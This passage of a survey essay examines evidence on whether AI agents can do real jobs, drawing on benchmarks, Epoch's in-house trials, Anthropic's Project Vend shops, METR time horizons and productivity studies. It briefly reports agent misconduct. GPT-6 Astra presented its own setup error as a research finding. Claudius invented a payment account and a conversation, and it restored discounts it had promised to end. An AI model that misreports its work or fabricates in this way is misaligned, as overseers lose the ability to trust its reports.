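Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that did not know a field's usual software often wrote their own scripts instead. About a third of the public tasks called mainly for graphical software, but most agents used it much less than that. Among well-built setups, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. This supports Mechanize's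 argument that agents need practice in more kinds of work, and suggests that Aschenbrenner's remedy of better tools would not be enough by itself.

Because the test is marked automatically, it can include only tasks whose results a program can check. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no program can decide whether the result is good. Paying clients often want something that does not exist yet, and part of the work is deciding what it should look like.

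### Why the scores differ so widely

GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands. With much the same setup, it passed 24% of the original Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index, so the differences in score come mostly from the tests.

| Test | Typical work | Average human time | Who judges | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
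| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio, 3D models | 29 hours | Three people | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Research, documents, spreadsheets | 7 hours | At least two experts | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Analysis for banks, consultancies and law firms | 2 hours | An AI with a list of required facts | 24% (January 2026), 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Files made with professional software | Hours to weeks | Mostly programs | 24.0% (original tasks), 45.9% (revised tasks, November 2026) |
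| MIT study | Text | | People with experience in the field | About 65% (late 2025) |

GDPval scores are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, even though both sets of judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. The main reason is probably the type of output. Models learn mainly from text and code, and they are much better at producing and checking a report than an animation. The Remote Labor Index may therefore understate what agents can do in a typical office, where few people make animations.

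The tests also differ in whether agents have to find the relevant information themselves. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, agents receive only the files they need, so someone has already done the searching for them. In APEX-Agents, they have to decide which files are relevant, as an employee does.

A stricter standard can greatly lower a score without any change in the work. The MIT researchers' figure drops from about 65% to below 50% when the required mark rises from 7 to 9, and GPT-6 Astra scores 73% on the revised Agents' Last Exam if unfinished work earns credit and 43% if it doesn't. Matching a professional is also a variable standard, because a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first. Even a very good human worker would therefore probably score below 100% on the Remote Labor Index.

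Scaffolds have a smaller but noticeable effect. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the original Agents' Last Exam in Cursor, a coding program, and 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On the first Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a graphical desktop, although the desktop is closer to how a person would do the work. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates models' abilities, because its scaffold has 79 special tools that models must learn and manage. They think models would do better by writing code instead.

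Because of these influences, ranking models from any one test is unwise. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on the original Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects. An employer choosing an agent for bookkeeping would learn more from a small trial on its own books than from either result.

### What a perfect score would leave untested

In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. It cannot ask what the client meant or revise its work after feedback. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks are not tied to any company's policies, procedures or strategy, and that removing private details may have made the data simpler than real records. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the tasks are low in persistence, and most are low in openness.

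A test of the month-end close would probably have the same limits. The assignment would either cover only a reconciliation or mention unbilled costs, so the agent would never have to notice on its own that the electricity bill was missing.

The tests also cover some parts of work much better than others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that agent tests overemphasise gathering information and working with computers, and recommends more attention to dealing with other people and to management and legal work. *READY or Not* (2026) adds that tests such as GDPval mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well, not how dependable an agent would be in daily operation. APEX-Agents partly addresses this with a stricter measure that counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all eight attempts.

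The tests' creators are more optimistic about what a very high score would mean. Sun and colleagues think agents that pass their test would be good enough for industry to adopt for the same work. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills it could apply to new jobs as they arose. Their projects are varied and mostly private, which makes narrow training difficult. But they acknowledge that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

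Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. On this view, higher scores are mainly evidence that AI can help more with separate tasks, and a test of whether it can replace workers would need complete pieces of work in realistic, messy conditions.

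This distinction matters less for some of the freelancers whose work is in the Remote Labor Index. Their clients already write a brief, wait for the result and decide whether to accept it. A client who can get an equally good 3D model from an agent has little reason to hire the freelancer for that project, even if the agent could never hold a permanent job.

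## Tests in real workplaces and over long stretches of work

An employer expects more of a new accountant than a client expects of a freelancer. The accountant has to find out where the company keeps its contracts and what the finance director considers finished. She should notice problems that nobody has mentioned, and she has to stay dependable for months. Tests of these abilities are rare because they take a lot of work to set up and a program usually cannot mark them.

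### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over to AI three tasks that he and his colleagues do. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, asked whether he would use the result, and forecast when an agent would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
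|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many small errors to keep | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on the article, about forty comments, because his colleagues also comment on his drafts. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and he decided it would be easier to start again. Moving an article takes him about two hours of tedious work. Claude, working in a browser, could not copy the whole text and began reading it screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT's browser agent got further, but its cursor hovered over the button that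 would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn article writing. He also doubted that he would lose his job if agents succeeded at all three tasks, since he would spend his time on whatever they still did badly.

Epoch repeated the exercise in October on a larger scale. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model received about as much context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

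In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria.

One of GPT-6 Astra's errors would have misled anyone who read only the model's conclusions. It was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Finding the mistake required checking how the experiment had been set up. Fable 5.1's worst result in graphic design was much easier to spot. Given many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart too crowded for readers to take in, while Epoch's own designer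 made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making such charts. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then omits some of the work agents have taken over.

In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees.

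These results are better evidence about virtual workers than most test scores, because the people who set the standard normally pay for the work. They are also rather harsh, since a new hire can ask questions and try again, and even an employee's first draft might not meet every criterion. Epoch is one small research organisation, and an employer with more routine work could well find more to hand over to AI.

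### Problems the client did not mention

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether agents notice things nobody asked about. Experienced tax professionals wrote and reviewed its 50 tax assignments. Each comes with a folder of typically about 30 files, and as many as 123, including contracts, payroll records and tax office notices. In one assignment, the client believes his silo-maintenance company operates only in Alabama, but a log records its crews working in five states, any of which might tax it.

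In another, a woman called Anna has moved out of her flat and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that both dates qualify. But Anna moved out in August 2024, so she would lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed past August 2027. None of Astra's five answers mentioned this deadline, while all of Claude Opus's did.

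Opus 5.5 made a different kind of mistake when a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement savings. It told them, without checking, that they were not legally married, and based its advice on that.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria for its assignment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed most often, at 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as with Anna's, first and third place differ by only four passes in 250, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The low pass rates are more informative, especially about the forecast by Douglas and Bricken that an agent would be filing tax returns by the end of 2026. But many of these assignments are harder than an ordinary personal return, so an agent that fails them could still be able to file one.

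Surge sells training data and the services of human experts to AI developers, so it benefits from a test on which every model does badly. That is a reason to be cautious about the 95% threshold, which Surge chose, but less of a reason to doubt Anna's case, because anyone can check the dates.

### Shops run by agents

Anthropic ran Project Vend with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of shops. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

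Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but that its shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

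In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase of its shop experiment, with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks had nearly disappeared. Anthropic credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius, the agent running the shop, look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive helped less, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius also nearly agreed to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop, they talked the agent into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, which left it more than $1,000 in debt.

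In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger premises, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The shop's agent hired human staff. Both businesses lost money in their first weeks, though any new business has set-up costs then. The café's agent ordered thousands of napkins and rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

Many of Claudius's mistakes came from giving customers what they asked for. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful is partly responsible, which would make this a flaw in their training rather than a lack of ability. Checklists and approvals can limit such mistakes, as they do for human staff. It is harder to explain the return of the discounts by helpfulness training, and their return fits Patel's argument that models do not learn on the job. But this evidence comes from a handful of shops whose customers enjoyed tricking the manager,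 and nobody ran the same shops with a human manager for comparison.

Simulations allow more trials. ORGWorld puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. In December, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about one time in six.

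Long games test some of the same ability to sustain work over many steps. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices limit later ones. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The models' training data included a lot about that game, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out this year. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. These results are relevant to Erdil's prediction that AI will beat any game on Steam in 2027, because they show that agents can play an unfamiliar game well, though still much worse than the best people.

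### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It does not measure the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times it uses experts' estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits an S-shaped *logistic* curve to the agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is

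success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, success is one half.

Progress on this measure has been very fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

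The newest numbers are also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeds at most of the tasks METR has. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes over 30 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that these tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

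The fitted curve can mislead even in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which seems inconsistent with a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon was that low because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis to allow for how much people differ in speed. If METR's human times were consistently off by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a twelve-hour horizon could be anything from five to 28 hours. Counting the people who failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The speed of progress is much better established than the length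 of the horizons, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's day of work. Its human testers start each task without background on the project, like a new hire or a contractor, so they take longer than someone who knows it. The tasks are also tidier than most work, and agents do worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Horizons also vary widely between fields. Ho cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, which could reduce a five-hour horizon to as little as three minutes.

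### From half the time to nearly every time

No employer would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one for higher reliability in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard rate*, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. The chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

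success = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the 50% horizon, acts as a half-life. Turned round, the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is t = h × log₂(1/p).

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing 16 hours of work, or two working days, its horizon at 80% reliability is about 5 hours (log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322, and 0.322 × 16 ≈ 5). At 99% reliability, the standard many employers would want, its horizon is about 14 minutes (log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145, and 0.0145 × 16 hours ≈ 14 minutes).

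Under this model, the same agent would complete eight hours of connected work 71% of the time, a 40-hour week 18% of the time and a 160-hour month 0.1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting through the month, it would need a half-life of about 1,050 hours, or six more doublings. That would take just over three years at the rate Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, and much less at the recent rate.

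### Where the half-life model fits and where it fails

Ord's model did quite well on the data he had. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of about 15. For later models, METR (2026) found that its logistic curve is probably too shallow, because it is very sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Both changes bring the two horizons closer together, as Ord's model predicts.

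Ord's formula fits short tasks badly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, whereas Ord's formula, with a half-life of one hour, predicts that success falls from 98% to 71%. Above half an hour difficulty does rise steadily, so going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks is a much bigger advance than going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

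People do not follow the formula either. Ord noted that their success rate on METR's tasks falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard implies, perhaps because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. An agent that learned to do this would become less likely to fail as a task went on, and its chance of completing a month-long task would be far higher than 0.1%.

No measurement settles this question, because METR has no month-long tasks and too few short ones to estimate a 99% horizon. The answer therefore depends on which curve one extends. The table applies three curves to a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The values of k are illustrative, though k = 1 is close to METR's original result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

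| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| Logistic, k = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9% |
| Logistic, k = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds | 20% |

The shallow curve gives the lowest success rates on short tasks and the highest on long ones. A virtual worker would have to do both, so a longer 50% horizon alone is weak evidence that a system could do the job.

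A deeper problem is that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. If the hazard were constant and the same for every task, GPT-5 would succeed at each one between 40 and 63% of the time. Instead, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anna's deadline, which one model missed five times and another caught five times, fits the same pattern. So does the finding that longer freelance projects are no harder for agents than short ones, since the kind of work seems to matter more there than its length.

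If an agent's failures depend on the kind of task, an employer can use a trial to find which kinds are safe to hand over, and the agent may do those reliably for much longer than 14 minutes. Running the agent again will not fix its failures on the other kinds, so a person has to keep doing those tasks or check the agent's work closely. An accountant's job includes both kinds, and new kinds of task come up that no trial covered.

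## Experiments with people who use assistants and agents

As long as agents fail at some of a job's tasks, employers will pair them with people. Researchers measure what AI adds to a person's work by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. In the most reliable studies, researchers choose at random who gets the AI. The results range from large gains to a clear loss, depending on the worker, the task and the age of the tool.

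### Assistants in customer support and offices

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers for a company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with colleagues who did not have it yet. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

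The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of good workers. People with two months' experience who used it did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the software broke down, workers remained more productive than they had been before using it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Experts had less to learn, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can also disrupt top performers' routines.

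GPT-3 dates from 2020, so we can't infer much about current tools from the size of these gains. The same is true of a large trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and co-authors, covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received Copilot at random. Before the trial, they spent almost 12 hours a week on email. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80% of recipients who used Copilot spent two hours less a week. An earlier version of the paper averaged over everyone with access, whether or not they used it, and found a saving of 1.3 hours a week (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 1.7).

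These workers answered as many email conversations as before. Dillon and her co-authors detected no change in the number or mix of people's tasks, and time in meetings stayed about the same. They suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole firm reorganises around AI.

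### Developers who were slower with AI

Early trials of coding assistants also found gains. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), developers in a laboratory experiment finished a small programming task 56% faster with an assistant. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, assistants increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained the most.

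METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, usually the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This gap is a reason to be cautious about workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them.

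*Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that the agent in this trial had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively instead of letting it work alone. The trial therefore tested something closer to an assistant than to a virtual worker.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
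|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| New trial, 10 people from the original | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New trial, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, because being told to do them without AI would be too painful.

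Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI, and AI saves 5% on them. She also has two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI reduces her total work from 80 hours to 42, but if she submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%. METR had also lowered its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

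Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but could not say by how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the speed-up from recent models as material. The agents in the trial are now about a year old, and developers who already disliked working without them would probably be even harder to recruit today.

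### Working with an agent instead of a colleague

These trials compare people with and without AI. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished advertisement.

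People with an agent each submitted about two more advertisements (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.3), an increase of 50%. The study's totals imply that two people together made between seven and eight advertisements, while one person with an agent made just under six. The agent therefore added less than a second person did, but it freed that person for other work.

Human judges rated the agent teams' text higher than the human teams' and their images slightly lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, both groups' ads attracted clicks at about the same rate and cost per click. People also delegated more to an agent, which wrote 58% of the text, than to a human partner, who wrote 50%. Those who delegated more got better text, but their ads resembled one another more. Ju and Aral did not assign people to delegate more or less, so delegation may not have caused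 either difference.

Their experiment had no group of people working alone, so it did not measure how much the agent helped compared with having no partner. Xu and colleagues describe other evidence that individuals with AI can match human teams without AI. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so current agents would probably do better, particularly with images.

Delegating work to AI can also slow people down. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 people and four agent systems on 16 tasks. People who used AI for steps within their usual workflow became 24% more efficient, while those who handed the work over became 18% slower, mainly because they had to check and debug the results. The agents alone finished around 90% faster than people, so reviewing their work took more time than they saved. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), some engineers also reported that prompting and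 checking can take longer than the time saved. But people in the 16-task study chose how to use AI, and those who handed over a whole task may have been the ones who found it hardest.

The same tool can save time for one occupation and not for another. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) randomly assigned people to edit a social media app's design with or without AI. Product managers saved time on the simpler edits, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. Designers can presumably make a simple edit faster than they can describe it.

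However, handing all the work to agents lowers quality. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents met clearly more of the requirements for office tasks than agents did alone, and the experts' scores held up on the hardest tasks. The study did not test the experts without agents, so their own work may explain much of their advantage.

### More code, but few more releases

The largest studies of coding agents are natural experiments, which compare people or companies before and after they adopt a tool. Several count merged *pull requests*, sets of changes that developers have proposed and then added to a project's shared code. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post by Schulz on Cursor's own site, describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the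 default. LeadDev reports that this estimate compares 24 organisations with only eight others, and that developers did not undo significantly more changes soon afterwards.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study. The engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so this gain is in addition to any from the assistant. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the busiest were the most likely to try them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also caution that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver.

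In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a version published for users.

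| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests created | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents, which complete an assignment alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

Each row gives the additional effect of one kind of tool. Someone who adopted all three would make about 180% more commits, but the measured gain in releases is only about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals for releases are roughly 2 to 18% for autocomplete and 15 to 25% for interactive agents. Autonomous agents could not publish releases, so the study does not show how much they helped people publish them. Counting lines of code overstates the gains because agents tend to write wordier code.

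Developers might adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check this, the three economists ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% increase, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

Developers therefore produce more code as tools become more autonomous, though better models explain part of the increase. Among developers who adopted Claude Code at its launch, the effect on commits levelled off during the summer of 2025 and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, although the tool was the same. Separating the effect of autonomy from that of better models would require a trial that gives people the same model at different levels of autonomy.

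### Why saved time may not become output

Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The economists call their model highly stylised, so this is suggestive evidence, not a measurement.

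Suppose a new version of a program takes 100 hours of work, including 40 spent writing code. If agents cut those 40 hours to 10, the same team can produce at most 43% more versions. If separate reviewers were already fully occupied, the team can't produce more until someone else takes on some of the reviewing. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. A trial that gives AI to individuals and leaves the rest of the firm unchanged will not measure any gains from such a reorganisation.

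Demand can limit output too. Solving customers' problems faster does not create more problems to solve, so a 15% gain in problems solved per hour leads to shorter waits or fewer support staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on which happened. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps has not. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

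### Trials without an empty desk

In all these trials, a person is still doing the job in both groups, so the results show how much AI helps that person, not how well it would do alone. If an accountant working with an agent notices that the electricity bill is missing, the trial records correct accounts for the pair, but not that the accounts would have been wrong without her. Nor would a 15% gain in her output mean that AI can do 15% of her job.

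These experiments can also underestimate what an agent can do alone. A developer may lose time explaining and checking work that the agent would have completed correctly without help, so METR's 19% slowdown does not show that AI was unable to do the tasks. Ju and Aral came closest to testing replacement, but their agent replaced one of two people for 40 minutes, and the other person still decided what to submit.

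A direct test would randomly assign some positions to agents and others to people for several months. It would have to count the hours that managers and colleagues spend on work the agents leave undone, because otherwise an agent could appear to fill a position when its work had passed to other staff. Some firms have already replaced support staff with AI, but they did not choose the positions at random.

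## Records of agents in use

In a trial, researchers decide who gets an agent and usually what for. Evidence of what people delegate in their ordinary work has to come from the logs AI companies keep and the figures a few employers publish. The logs cover millions of sessions, far more than any experiment, but they record only what passes between a person and the software. They could look much the same whether a firm's accountant sends her reconciliations to Claude or the firm has dismissed its accountant.

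### Delegation and collaboration

The best-known records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For privacy reasons, Claude sorts the conversations instead of Anthropic's staff. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) lists five types of conversation and groups them into *automation* and *augmentation*. The accountant from the month-end close could produce all five in a morning:

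| Type | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | She asks for the differences between two lists |
| Feedback loop | Automation | She asks for a letter to a supplier, then for a shorter one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | She and Claude work out the notes for the finance director together |
| Validation | Augmentation | She asks Claude to check an entry she has drafted |
| Learning | Augmentation | She asks how to treat costs that nobody has billed yet |

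Automation here means the user asks for a result and adds little to it. The accountant's first request counts as automation even though she downloaded the lists herself and will check and post the correction. Feedback loops and task iteration are also hard to tell apart, and the choice between them depends on Claude's judgement.

In the January edition, which uses data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on its chat website as augmentation and 45% as automation. Companies delegate more when they build Claude into their own software through its *API*, which lets one program call another. Automation made up about 75% of that traffic, close to the 77% of business uses Anthropic reported in September.

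By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly in chat and automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were delegating less. Many casual users were joining at the time, and the increase in chat came from people checking things and learning. Coding tasks that people used to work through with Claude in chat were moving to the API, where they delegate more. Claude Code, which splits one piece of work into many small calls, had also become a large part of API traffic, so the fall in automation may partly reflect a change in the sample's makeup.

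The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses a finer measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decided by itself in each conversation. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task. When the output was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, ratings were still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, though people who want to delegate may also choose the product that suits them.

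People stay more involved in tasks from better-paid occupations. Conversations about these tasks had about one and a half times as many turns as those about tasks from the worst-paid occupations, and Claude wrote more in each turn. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping these workers more than displacing them, but the evidence is weak because a firm could use long, collaborative sessions to get the same work done with fewer people.

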